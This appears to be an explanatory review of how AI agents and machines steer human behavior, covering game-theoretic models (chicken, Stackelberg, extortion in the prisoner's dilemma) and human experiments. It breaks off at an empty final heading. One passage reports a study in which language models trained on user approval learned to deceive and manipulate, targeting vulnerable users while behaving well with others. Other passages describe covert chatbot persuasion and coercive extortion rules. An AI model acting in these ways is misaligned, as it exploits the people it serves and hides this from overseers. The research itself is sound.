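# AI agents that shape human behavior in mixed human and machine populations

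## What does it mean for machines to shape human behavior in a shared population?

An autonomous car in heavy traffic needs to change lanes, but the gap beside it is too short. The car edges toward the line, and the driver behind it in the next lane brakes, which opens the gap. Drivers do this to one another every day, but here a computer program has changed what a person did. Such programs now also set prices, trade in markets, play games and work in teams alongside people. Research on how they change human behavior in these settings draws on robotics, game theory, economics and sociology.

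Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, used the lane change to argue that other drivers react to an autonomous car, contrary to a common assumption in the autonomous driving industry that they are like moving obstacles to avoid. A driver may brake, for example, because a car is edging into their lane. Planning software that ignores this reaction may wait a long time for a gap, because other drivers have no reason to open one until the car starts to move over.

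### Agents, mixed populations and influence

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) include programs ranging from bots that follow a few written rules to chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) cite a narrower definition, which counts a system as an agent only if it would adapt its behavior when its actions began to affect the world differently. This excludes bots with fixed rules. The broader definition is more useful for studying human behavior because people respond to simple bots too. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fraction of bots behaving at random improved coordination among people.

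A mixed population is a group in which people and agents interact and affect one another's results. City traffic is becoming one. In August 2026, the driverless-car company Waymo was deploying its vehicles to 15 US cities, and the number was growing, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). There is evidence that a mixed group does not behave like a weighted average of an all-human group and an all-machine one. In experiments reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups played a repeated game of describing things to one another, and their behavior did not change steadily as the share of language-model agents rose.

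Influence is a change in a person's behavior that an agent's actions cause and that raises the agent's own reward, the score that its designers built it to increase. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give a formal version for robots. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything observed so far. Suppose the robot starts with policy $\pi_R^0$ and the person with policy $\pi_H^0$. A new robot policy $\pi_R'$ is influential if

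- its expected total reward is higher than that of $\pi_R^0$, and
- the person, when facing it, follows a policy different from $\pi_H^0$.

A car fails the first condition if it startles a driver but gains nothing by it, and the second if it finds a quicker route without anyone reacting. Read literally, the two conditions could also both hold by coincidence, such as when a car takes a quicker route and happens to annoy a driver on the way. The plain-language definition excludes such cases because it requires the change in the person to be what raises the reward.

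An agent can influence a person in this sense only if the agent's reward depends on what the person does and the person is willing to change course in response to the agent. The person may or may not end up worse off under this definition. In one of Sagheb and colleagues' examples, the car merges in front of a speeding driver to slow the driver to a safe speed.

### Action, words and appearance

The car in the opening example influenced the driver through action, not words. Its movement changed what was sensible for the driver to do.

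Persuasion through words acts on what a person believes or feels moved to do, and it can be strong under the right conditions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid UK adults to talk with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. In the second of two experiments, these participants were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

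Outside a paid survey, it is hard to get people into a persuasive conversation at all. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject was relevant. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation on the topic moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Despite changes to the platform meant to bring the subject up more often, 40% of those assigned to the covert version never had a conversation that mentioned it. By contrast, when a car edges into a lane, the driver behind has to respond, interested or not.

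A machine's appearance can also affect how people behave. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) sent a robotic service table to 44 students who were waiting for course credit. It carried a tablet that invited them to fill in a 300-question survey. Half the students met a version 95 cm tall and half a version 132 cm tall. The students complied more with the shorter robot, although people tend to comply more with taller people. The study was small, and because an experimenter steered the table by remote control, it provides evidence about the effect of the robot's appearance but little about how an agent would choose to act.

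Experiments on how machines influence people through their actions have to separate the effect of what the machine does from the effect of what people think it is. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment that did this. Participants played a repeated game with a human or a bot, and the experimenters told them, truly or falsely, which it was. The bots drew out more cooperation than humans did, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. An experiment that varied only the partner's behavior or only its label would have missed half of this result.

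### How influence arises without an instruction

A car's software can influence human drivers without being explicitly programmed to do so. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a planner that used a model of how a human driver would respond to each action the car might take. The planner searched for the actions that would earn the car the most reward after the driver responded. It selected merging in front of a person so that they slowed down, blocking two lanes so that they moved to a third, and backing up slightly at an intersection so that they went first. The researchers had not programmed any of these actions as signals. The planner selected them because the car's reward depended on where the human driver ended up.

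An agent can also learn to shape human behavior without any model of people, through reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts toward the actions that have brought more reward over time. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes an internet platform where the program experiments on the users themselves and the reward may be their clicks. The program then learns to increase its reward largely by learning what gets people to act.

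Carroll and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to influence someone when its actions can affect its reward through that person's behavior or state of mind. They add that an agent with this incentive may not act on it, since it may have had too little data or training to discover the connection, or too little ability to use it. The time horizon also matters, because a recommendation program that optimizes over many steps could work toward getting someone addicted, which it cannot do in a single step.

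*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) is an early demonstration of an agent finding such a path. Williams and Carroll trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, and when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify those users and behave properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is evidence of what training can produce, but not of how real people would have reacted.

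### Payoffs, best responses and the game of chicken

Game theory describes encounters in which each player's outcome depends on the others' choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, in any unit that allows comparison. For example, Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, measure payoffs in seconds and ask how much time a pedestrian would give up to avoid a collision. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing alone.

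The lane change fits the game of chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Yielding means giving way when the two parties cannot both go first. In the table, the car's payoff comes first and the driver's second.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Car goes** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The car does better to yield if the driver goes, since it gets 1 instead of 0, and to go if the driver yields, since it gets 3 instead of 2. The same is true for the driver. So there are two equilibria in which the players make definite choices. In one, the car goes and the driver yields, and in the other, the reverse happens. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs.

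There is one more equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. Say the driver yields with probability $p$. The car then expects

$$\text{from yielding: } 2p + 1(1-p) = 1 + p$$

$$\text{from going: } 3p + 0(1-p) = 3p$$

If one of these were larger, the car would always choose that option. It mixes only when they are equal, and $1 + p = 3p$ gives $p = 1/2$. By symmetry, the car also yields half the time, and each player earns 1.5 on average. This is a poor result for both players because they collide in a quarter of encounters, which brings their average joint payoff down to 3. Every outcome without a collision has a joint payoff of 4.

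A worse crash makes both players more careful. If the crash payoff is −8 instead of 0, each yields 90% of the time by the same calculation. The figure never reaches 100%, however bad the crash, because the best response to someone who is certain to yield is to go. Soni and Fox describe how this affects cautious robots, in what roboticists call the freezing robot problem: pedestrians quickly learn that they can step in front of a machine that always stops, and the machine may then hardly move.

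The same reasoning shows how an agent can get a person to yield. With the payoffs in the table, yielding is the driver's best response when the car is more likely than not to go. If the driver expects the car to go and therefore yields, a car that does go gets 3 and the driver gets 1. Game theorists call it a Stackelberg game when one side commits first and the other responds.

How much the driver loses depends on the starting point. Compared with the random equilibrium, the driver's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1, and there are no more crashes. On a real road, though, the driver already in the lane usually has priority, so traffic rules have in effect picked the equilibrium in which the merging car waits. An agent that pushes in anyway replaces that equilibrium with the one in which the driver yields, and the driver's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

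These equilibria are not forecasts of what people will do. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) explains that the full game between a robot and a person is too hard to compute, that it usually has many equilibria, and that solving it is a bad description of how people make everyday decisions. The work Dragan summarizes often makes the simpler assumption that the person takes the robot's behavior as given and plays a best response to it. This makes the person easy to steer in the model, because it rules out any attempt by the person to steer the robot back.

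### Other standard games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower when both defect than when both cooperate. Repeating the game can encourage cooperation, since a player may cooperate in one round to keep the other cooperating in later rounds. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played a repeated version against the language model GPT-5.2. Letting the person and the model chat before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%.

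The stag hunt is a game about trust in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter's best response is to do what the other does, so both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. Hunting the stag is better for both, but a hunter who tries it gets nothing if the partner goes after a hare.

In a congestion game, a choice gets worse as more people make it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, used a game with two identical roads. The trip takes $20 + 80n/N$ minutes when $n$ of $N$ commuters choose the same road, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Groups of language-model agents given a certain traffic warning stayed near a split of 47 commuters on one road and 3 on the other for 100 rounds. This split is not a Nash equilibrium,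 because anyone on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes and could get there in 26.4 by switching alone.

### Three separate questions

A claim that a machine shapes human behavior raises three questions that must be answered separately: whether the person's behavior changes, who gains from the change, and whether the person would object to how the machine caused it.

To determine whether an agent changed a person's behavior, we have to compare what the person did with what they would have done otherwise. That comparison does not show who benefited. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The agent may do this because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, or mainly because an insurer requires a certain pattern of behavior, and the nudge is the same in both cases. For this reason, *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots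 that adapt to their users, holds that evaluators need to consider the user's own goals, as well as detect influence, to identify manipulation.

Whether the person would object depends partly on what they can see. Scholars disagree about where manipulation begins, but many of their definitions involve concealment. Carroll and colleagues explain that concealment matters because someone who does not know that a system is trying to change their behavior cannot consent to it and may fail to resist. The driver in the next lane can see the car coming over and may not mind losing a second to it, but might mind a lot if they learned that the car chose that gap because its software had classified them as someone who brakes.

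## How can a machine steer a person who is responding rationally?

In the lane-change game of chicken, a car that is certain to go gets a payoff of 3 and the driver gets 1, because the driver's best response is to yield. The driver makes no mistake and believes nothing false. By committing, the car changes which action is best for the driver, and this works on anyone who reliably picks the best action.

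The car's commitment not to give way works only if the driver notices and believes it. If the driver went anyway, the car would do better to give way, so a driver who expects it to back down at the last moment has a reason to go. Software has an advantage over a human driver here because it can follow the same rule in every encounter, and people who meet it often can learn the rule. This consistency is a disadvantage for a car that stops for everyone, because people can learn that it will let them go first.

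Write $h$ for the person's action and $m$ for the machine's. Let $c_H(h,m)$ and $c_M(h,m)$ be their costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed, so lower is better. In a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the machine, the machine takes the action that costs it least once the person has made a best response:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\, c_M(h(m), m), \qquad h(m) = \arg\min_h\, c_H(h, m)$$

Here "arg min" means the choice that makes the cost smallest. If the person leads, the roles swap.

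Leading is usually an advantage. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a theorem that in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a random mix of actions does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game with both players moving at once. A leader who can't randomize may do worse. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A leader who has to announce one face always loses, but one who commits to tossing a fair coin wins half the time.

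### Loss-averse people

People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and this affects how strong a threat has to be. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, measures each outcome $o$ from a reference point $r$:

$$v(o,r) = \begin{cases} (o-r)^{0.88} & \text{if } o \ge r \\ -2.25\,(r-o)^{0.88} & \text{if } o < r \end{cases}$$

It also replaces each probability $p$ with a weight $p^{\gamma}/(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma})^{1/\gamma}$, which exaggerates small probabilities. The usual value of $\gamma$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

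*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses this theory to simulate people playing against AI. In its version of chicken, both players get 0 if both yield and −10 if both go. If only one goes, that player gets 1 and the other gets −1. Suppose the other player goes with probability $q$. A player who cares only about the average payoff expects $-q$ from yielding and $1-11q$ from going, so yielding is better once $q$ exceeds 10%.

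Applying prospect theory to the same payoffs gives a threshold of about 2% when the reference point is 0. If the player takes going first for granted, the reference point is 1, yielding always counts as a loss, and the threshold rises to about 7%. In theory, then, loss-averse people yield to weaker threats, but less readily when they feel entitled to go first.

The simulations did not show that loss aversion gives the AI a general advantage. They included three types of player: a reward-maximizing learner that represented the AI, a loss-averse learner that represented a person, and a loss-averse player that knew the payoffs and never adapted. The third player chose its action by working out the opponent's best reply to each option, as a Stackelberg leader does. In chicken without memory of past rounds, it always went, and both kinds of learner had to give way. Two players of this third type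 crashed in every round.

Waldner and colleagues found that the AI had no clear advantage over the loss-averse learner in the game of chicken. The loss-averse learner did worse in a game where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different option, and it never came out ahead of another type of player in that game. Overall, which player adapted mattered more than which was loss-averse. No people took part, and the paper presents the model as an early framework, not a prediction of how people behave.

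### Committing to a rule

A machine can also commit to a response for each thing the person might do. In the lane-change example, where both parties get 2 if both yield, the car could commit to yielding if the driver yields and going if the driver goes. The driver then gets 2 from yielding and 0 from going, so both yield. When the players can commit only to single actions, this outcome is unstable because either one could gain by going.

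This is a reverse Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a rule that maps the follower's action to its own. *Single-Stage Causal Incentive Design via Optimal Interventions*, which uses the name "inverse Stackelberg game", treats the design of incentives in general as a game of this kind. A sales commission is an everyday example, since the employer announces how pay will depend on sales and the employee then decides how hard to work. If the machine leads with a rule $\pi$, the person's best response $r(\pi)$ and the machine's best rule are

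$$r(\pi) = \arg\min_h\, c_H(h, \pi(h)), \qquad \pi^* = \arg\min_\pi\, c_M\big(r(\pi),\, \pi(r(\pi))\big)$$

There is also a case in which neither side leads but each has a belief, called a conjecture, about how the other will react to a change in its own action. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each player's conjecture matches the other's actual rule, and each rule is the best one given the conjecture. Let $v_H$ be the rule that gives the person's action for each machine action, and $v_M$ the rule that gives the machine's action for each action by the person. The actions $(h^*, m^*)$ have to satisfy

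$$h^* = \arg\min_h\, c_H(h, v_M(h)), \qquad m^* = \arg\min_m\, c_M(v_H(m), m)$$

and the rules themselves have to satisfy

$$v_H(m) = \arg\min_h\, c_H\big(h,\; m + v_M(h) - v_M(h^*)\big)$$

$$v_M(h) = \arg\min_m\, c_M\big(h + v_H(m) - v_H(m^*),\; m\big)$$

The second pair of conditions means that each rule remains the best reply when the other player departs from the equilibrium.

### A game with a hidden partner

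Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people end up at these equilibria. They ran three experiments online, with 20 people in each. The participants moved a cursor from side to side, which set $h$ between −1 and 1, and tried to keep a rectangle on the screen as small as possible. The rectangle's height showed the person's cost. This also depended on a number $m$, which a program chose and the participants could not see. The two costs were

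$$c_H(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

$$c_M(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm$$

The researchers chose these functions so that each kind of equilibrium would be at a different point. The costs in the table follow from the formulas.

| Outcome | Person's action $h$ | Machine's action $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
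|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, machine leads | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

In the ordinary Stackelberg game led by the machine, which the experiments did not include, the machine commits to a single action and could lower its cost only from 0.020 to 0.016. If it committed to a rule instead, it could lower its cost to zero.

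**Changing the machine's speed.** In one experiment, the machine adjusted its action by gradient descent, which means taking small steps in the direction that lowers its cost. For this cost function, the step is

$$m_{\text{new}} = m - \alpha(m - h) = (1-\alpha)\,m + \alpha h$$

The machine updated its action 60 times a second. At $\alpha = 0$, it stayed at −0.2, its part of the Nash equilibrium. At $\alpha = 0.003$, it closed about a sixth of the gap between $m$ and $h$ each second, and at $\alpha = 1$ it matched the cursor immediately. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven values of $\alpha$.

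When the machine did not move, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium, and when it moved fastest, they ended up near the equilibrium in which they lead. Their cost was lower in the second case. According to the formulas, the machine's cost is 0.020 at both equilibria.

**Estimating the person's reactions.** In another experiment, the machine followed a rule of the form $m = Lh$ plus a constant. It played pairs of trials that differed only in the constant and compared how far the person's action and its own had moved. The ratio gave an estimate of the person's reaction, $L_H$. The machine then switched to the rule that was best if this reaction stayed the same:

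$$L_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 - 2L_H}{1 - L_H}$$

The person then reacted differently to the new rule, so the machine estimated again, ten times in all. Theory predicts that $L$ rises from 1 to $(-1+\sqrt{41})/4$, or about 1.35, the value at which the two conjectures are consistent. The machine's final rules did not differ significantly from this prediction, though people's actions stopped a little short of their predicted values. The person gained from the process and the machine lost, as predicted in the table.

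**Adjusting the rule by its results.** In the remaining experiment, the machine used the rule $m = Lh$ and searched for a better $L$. Under this rule, the person's cost depends only on $h$:

$$c_H(h, Lh) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{L}{3} + \tfrac{7L^2}{30}\right)h^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{15} - \tfrac{22L}{75}\right)h + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the person's best response:

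$$h = \frac{22L - 10}{35L^2 - 50L + 75}$$

At $L = 1$, where the machine started, the person's best response is $h = 0.2$. At $L = 5/11$, the numerator is zero, so the best response is $h = 0$. The rule then gives $m = 0$ as well, which is the machine's optimum.

At $h = 0$, if the machine's action stayed fixed, the person could lower their cost by moving left, at a rate of 2/15 per unit. Under the rule, moving left also lowers $m$, which raises the person's cost at a rate of $22L/75$. The machine sets $L = 5/11$ so that these effects cancel and the person has no reason to move.

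The machine did not calculate this price from the person's cost function, which it never used. It played one trial with slope $L$ and one with slope $L + \Delta$, compared its own cost in the two, and moved $L$ in the direction that lowered it:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L - 2\cdot\frac{\tilde{c}_M(L+\Delta) - \tilde{c}_M(L)}{\Delta}$$

Here $\tilde{c}_M(L)$ is the machine's typical cost in a trial with slope $L$. After ten rounds, people's actions had moved well away from 0.2 and no longer differed significantly from zero. The predicted cost to the person rises from 0.080 at the starting point to 0.096, while the machine's falls from 0.020 to zero. The person is still better off than at the Nash equilibrium, so whether the steering harmed them depends on which outcome we use for comparison.

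The evidence that people reached the machine's exact optimum is weaker than the evidence that they moved toward it. The test against zero gave p = 0.07, and the average action was still 0.7 standard deviations away. The final slopes did differ significantly from 5/11. The test statistics and effect sizes listed for this experiment fit a sample of 10 people, not the stated 20.

### Why speed helped the person and the rule helped the machine

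When the machine copied the cursor instantly, a person who moved it saw the effect of both actions at once. Making the rectangle small therefore meant minimizing $c_H(h,h)$, which is lowest at 0.2. The person had become the leader without trying to, because they moved slowly compared with the machine and its reaction was completely predictable. Chasnov and colleagues note that the shift would not have happened if people had also used gradient descent and treated the machine's action as fixed. Changing the speed of one such learner does not change where the two converge.

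In the experiment that steered people to the machine's optimum, the speeds were reversed, with the person adapting faster than the machine. The person had 20 seconds to settle into a best response, and the machine changed its rule only between trials. *Deep mechanism design*, which discusses using machine learning to design economic rules, describes a similar arrangement for training, in which simulated players adapt quickly in an inner loop and a planner adjusts the rule slowly in an outer loop. If both adapt at similar speeds, the planner is always fitting the rule to behavior that has already changed.

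Changing the rule slowly is not enough, though. The machine that estimated people's reactions also changed its rule only between trials, and its cost went up. It picked each new rule as if the person would keep reacting the same way. The machine that reached its optimum measured its cost after the person had adapted to each rule, so its measurements included the person's response.

The same technique can also benefit the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), a machine made small changes to its rule to find the person's optimum instead of its own. Eighty people played the version with one action on each side, ten for each of eight starting guesses about where that optimum was.

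### How far the results carry

Chasnov and colleagues repeated the steering experiment with a different starting rule and with other machine optima on a small grid around zero, and people again moved toward the machine's optimum. They also repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic cost functions and found similar shifts. The detailed figures come from the 2023 preprint. The abstract of the version published in *Scientific Reports* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, August 2025) makes the same central claim, that the machine can steer people to its optimum.

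These were small groups playing a very simple game. Each side controlled a single number, whereas a driver chooses speed, position and timing together. The researchers also set the participants' goals and paid everyone $2 regardless of how well they did. Outside an experiment, people have their own goals, which may change or conflict, and an agent may be unable to tell when they have settled on a response.

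Participants could not see the machine's actions, and none mentioned an opponent in the comments they left afterward. This matters most for the question of steering, because someone who knew that the machine was testing rules on them could try to mislead it, for example by accepting a high cost in some trials so that a rule they disliked appeared to work badly. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that a person could reason at the machine's level, and that the machine could then go a level higher, and so on. They did not see this happen, but their participants had little chance to try it.

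Steering also has theoretical limits. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies no-regret learners, which over time do about as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. It shows that an agent can learn to steer such a player to the Stackelberg outcome only under further assumptions about how the player learns. The agent therefore needs a counterpart who not only does well over time but also responds in a pattern it can exploit.

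Some evidence comes from outside on-screen games. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people did a tracking task with a robot that continually estimated how much weight each of them put on accuracy. When they were told to take an active part, the estimates leveled off within about 15 seconds, and the paper describes the behavior as an "apparent Nash equilibrium". This suggests that people adapt to a physical machine in a fairly orderly way, but the robot was designed to assist them, not to steer them toward a separate goal.

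### What people can see

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) followed up on the effect of the machine's speed. The participant and the machine each controlled one or two numbers, and the participant tried to keep a circle as small as possible. Each version of the game had 30 participants. People again played near the Nash equilibrium when the machine was slow. When it was fast, they moved to near the equilibrium in which the person leads, and their costs fell.

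In the version with two numbers on each side, the machine's cost was lowest at an intermediate speed, $\alpha = 0.01$, where it was close to zero. The machine's optimum lay halfway between the two equilibria, and people ended up near it when the machine used this speed. An agent could therefore have steered people close to its optimum in this game just by choosing its own speed, without designing a rule.

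A separate group of 30 people saw more information. In place of the circle, they had a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions. This moved their actions toward the Nash equilibrium, and at the intermediate speed their costs went up. The likely reason is that the grid, though correct at each moment, showed costs only for the machine's current action. Those costs are accurate when the machine is slow, but when it reacts quickly, they change as soon as the person moves. People without the grid had to learn from what actually happened to the circle, which included the machine's reaction.

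### Believing that the machine already knows

In all of these games, the machine actually responded to the person. People may also change their behavior because they believe a machine has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with 1,305 people in four studies based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.

Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. They were told that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that Box B held $3 if it had predicted they would take only that box, and was empty otherwise. Their choice could no longer change what was inside, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In reality, the AI did not predict anyone's choice.

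In one study, 41% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided what was in Box B. In a larger study, the figures were 45% for the AI and 15.3% for a random generator. Some participants in that study first had a short chat with a language model that asked about their decisions and ended by suggesting it knew what they would do. Of these, 42% gave up the dollar, so the chat made no significant difference. Across the two studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random device.

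If the AI could wait for each choice and fill Box B only for people who left Box A alone, it would be committing to a rule, like the leader in a reverse Stackelberg game. The best response would then be to leave Box A alone. In the experiment, the AI could no longer react by the time people chose, but many people acted as if it could.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Causal reasoning recommends both boxes, because the choice cannot affect their contents. Evidential reasoning treats the choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If the prediction is right with probability $q$ whichever option the person takes, then this reasoning gives an expected payoff of

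$$\text{Box B only: } 3q \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1 + 3(1-q) = 4 - 3q$$

Taking only Box B is better when $q$ is above two thirds. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is below that threshold. At 62%, they should expect $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both, so the average belief does not justify giving up the dollar even by evidential reasoning. Their estimates were also similar whether they took one box or two. Naito and Shirado conclude that believing the AI is accurate is not enough and that people must also link their own choice to the prediction.

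Giving up the dollar reduced earnings by an estimated 10.7% to 42.9%. The lower figure applies if Box B is full, so that people lose $1 out of $4. The higher figure applies if it is empty, so that they lose the only dollar available. Both figures overstate how much people lost by believing in the AI, because they include people who would also have left Box A when facing a random device.

The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In another study, participants read about everyday situations in which they could give up a benefit, such as by declining a job interview after a different company had predicted whether they would interview elsewhere. They gave up the benefit in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

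The last study repeated the box game for five rounds and told people the result after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share who took only Box B fell over time but was still 30.6% in the final round. By then, anyone who had taken only Box B every time had seen four wrong predictions. The final share was twice the 15.3% seen with the random generator in the earlier study, though the comparison is imperfect because people in that study played just once.

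Across both halves of the group, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But part of the rise may have occurred simply because people who kept finding Box B empty learned to take the sure dollar.

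## How can a machine shape what a person learns over many rounds?

A machine that interacts repeatedly with the same person can influence which of that person's choices turn out well. People tend to repeat choices that have worked well for them, so over many rounds the machine can affect what they learn to do. The methods range from a rule made of four numbers to neural networks trained on records of human play.

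### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that some simple strategies can force an unfair split on the other player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists had generally assumed for decades that this was impossible. The game's usual payoffs are as follows, with the machine's first.

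| | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Machine defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The machine's rule consists of the probabilities that it cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. These are $p_{CC}$, $p_{CD}$, $p_{DC}$ and $p_{DD}$, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and the machine's move is listed first. Let $v_{CC}$, $v_{CD}$, $v_{DC}$ and $v_{DD}$ be the shares of rounds in a long game that end in each outcome.

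There are two ways to calculate how often the machine cooperates. We can count the rounds in which it did, which gives $v_{CC} + v_{CD}$. Or we can apply its rule to the outcome of each preceding round, which gives $p_{CC}v_{CC} + p_{CD}v_{CD} + p_{DC}v_{DC} + p_{DD}v_{DD}$. Over a long game the two must agree, so

$$(p_{CC}-1)\,v_{CC} + (p_{CD}-1)\,v_{CD} + p_{DC}\,v_{DC} + p_{DD}\,v_{DD} = 0$$

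This equation holds whatever the person does, and the machine can choose its four probabilities to turn it into a statement about scores. Let $P$ be the payoff when both defect. For each outcome, the machine sets the number in front of $v$ equal to

$$\varphi\,\big[(\text{machine's payoff} - P) - k\,(\text{person's payoff} - P)\big]$$

where $\varphi$ is a small positive constant. Adding up over all outcomes turns the payoffs into average scores, $s_X$ for the machine and $s_Y$ for the person. The equation becomes $\varphi[(s_X - P) - k(s_Y - P)] = 0$, or

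$$s_X - P = k\,(s_Y - P)$$

For every point the person earns above $P$, the machine earns $k$ points. Press and Dyson reached the same relation through a longer derivation that uses determinants, and they call $k$ the extortion factor.

With $k = 3$ and $P = 1$, the machine's rule works out like this:

| Last round (machine, person) | Machine's payoff − 1 | Person's payoff − 1 | First minus 3 × second | Chance that the machine cooperates next |
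|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | $1 - 4\varphi$ |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | $1 - 13\varphi$ |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | $7\varphi$ |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since a probability can't be negative, $\varphi$ can be at most 1/13. At that value, the machine cooperates 69% of the time after both have cooperated, 54% of the time after it has defected and the person has cooperated, and never after the person has defected.

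Suppose the person always cooperates, and let $x$ be the share of rounds in which the machine also cooperates. Then $x = (1-4\varphi)x + 7\varphi(1-x)$, which gives $x = 7/11$ for any $\varphi$. The machine averages $3 \times 7/11 + 5 \times 4/11 = 3.73$ and the person $3 \times 7/11 = 1.91$. If the person always defects instead, the machine soon stops cooperating and both get 1. The person therefore does best by cooperating in every round, although this raises the machine's payoff above 1 by three times as much as the person's.

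As $k$ grows and the machine's strategy becomes greedier, the machine's best possible score approaches a limit of 4.33, but the person's approaches 1, which they could get by defecting.

The machine can also use a rule of this kind to fix the other player's score. For example, a rule that cooperates with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after the four outcomes holds the other player's long-run average score at exactly 2, whatever they do. The machine can choose any score from 1 to 3, but it can't fix its own score this way. Press and Dyson point out that someone could switch between such rules to reward almost any behavior, such as an arbitrary feature of the other player's last 1,000 moves.

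In one set of simulations, players who kept making small changes to raise their own score always ended up cooperating fully with an extortioner. But a player who believes the extortioner might relent has a reason to hold out. This resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, which leaves both worse off. Holding out achieves nothing if the extortioner is a machine that has committed to its rule.

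### What people did when programs extorted them

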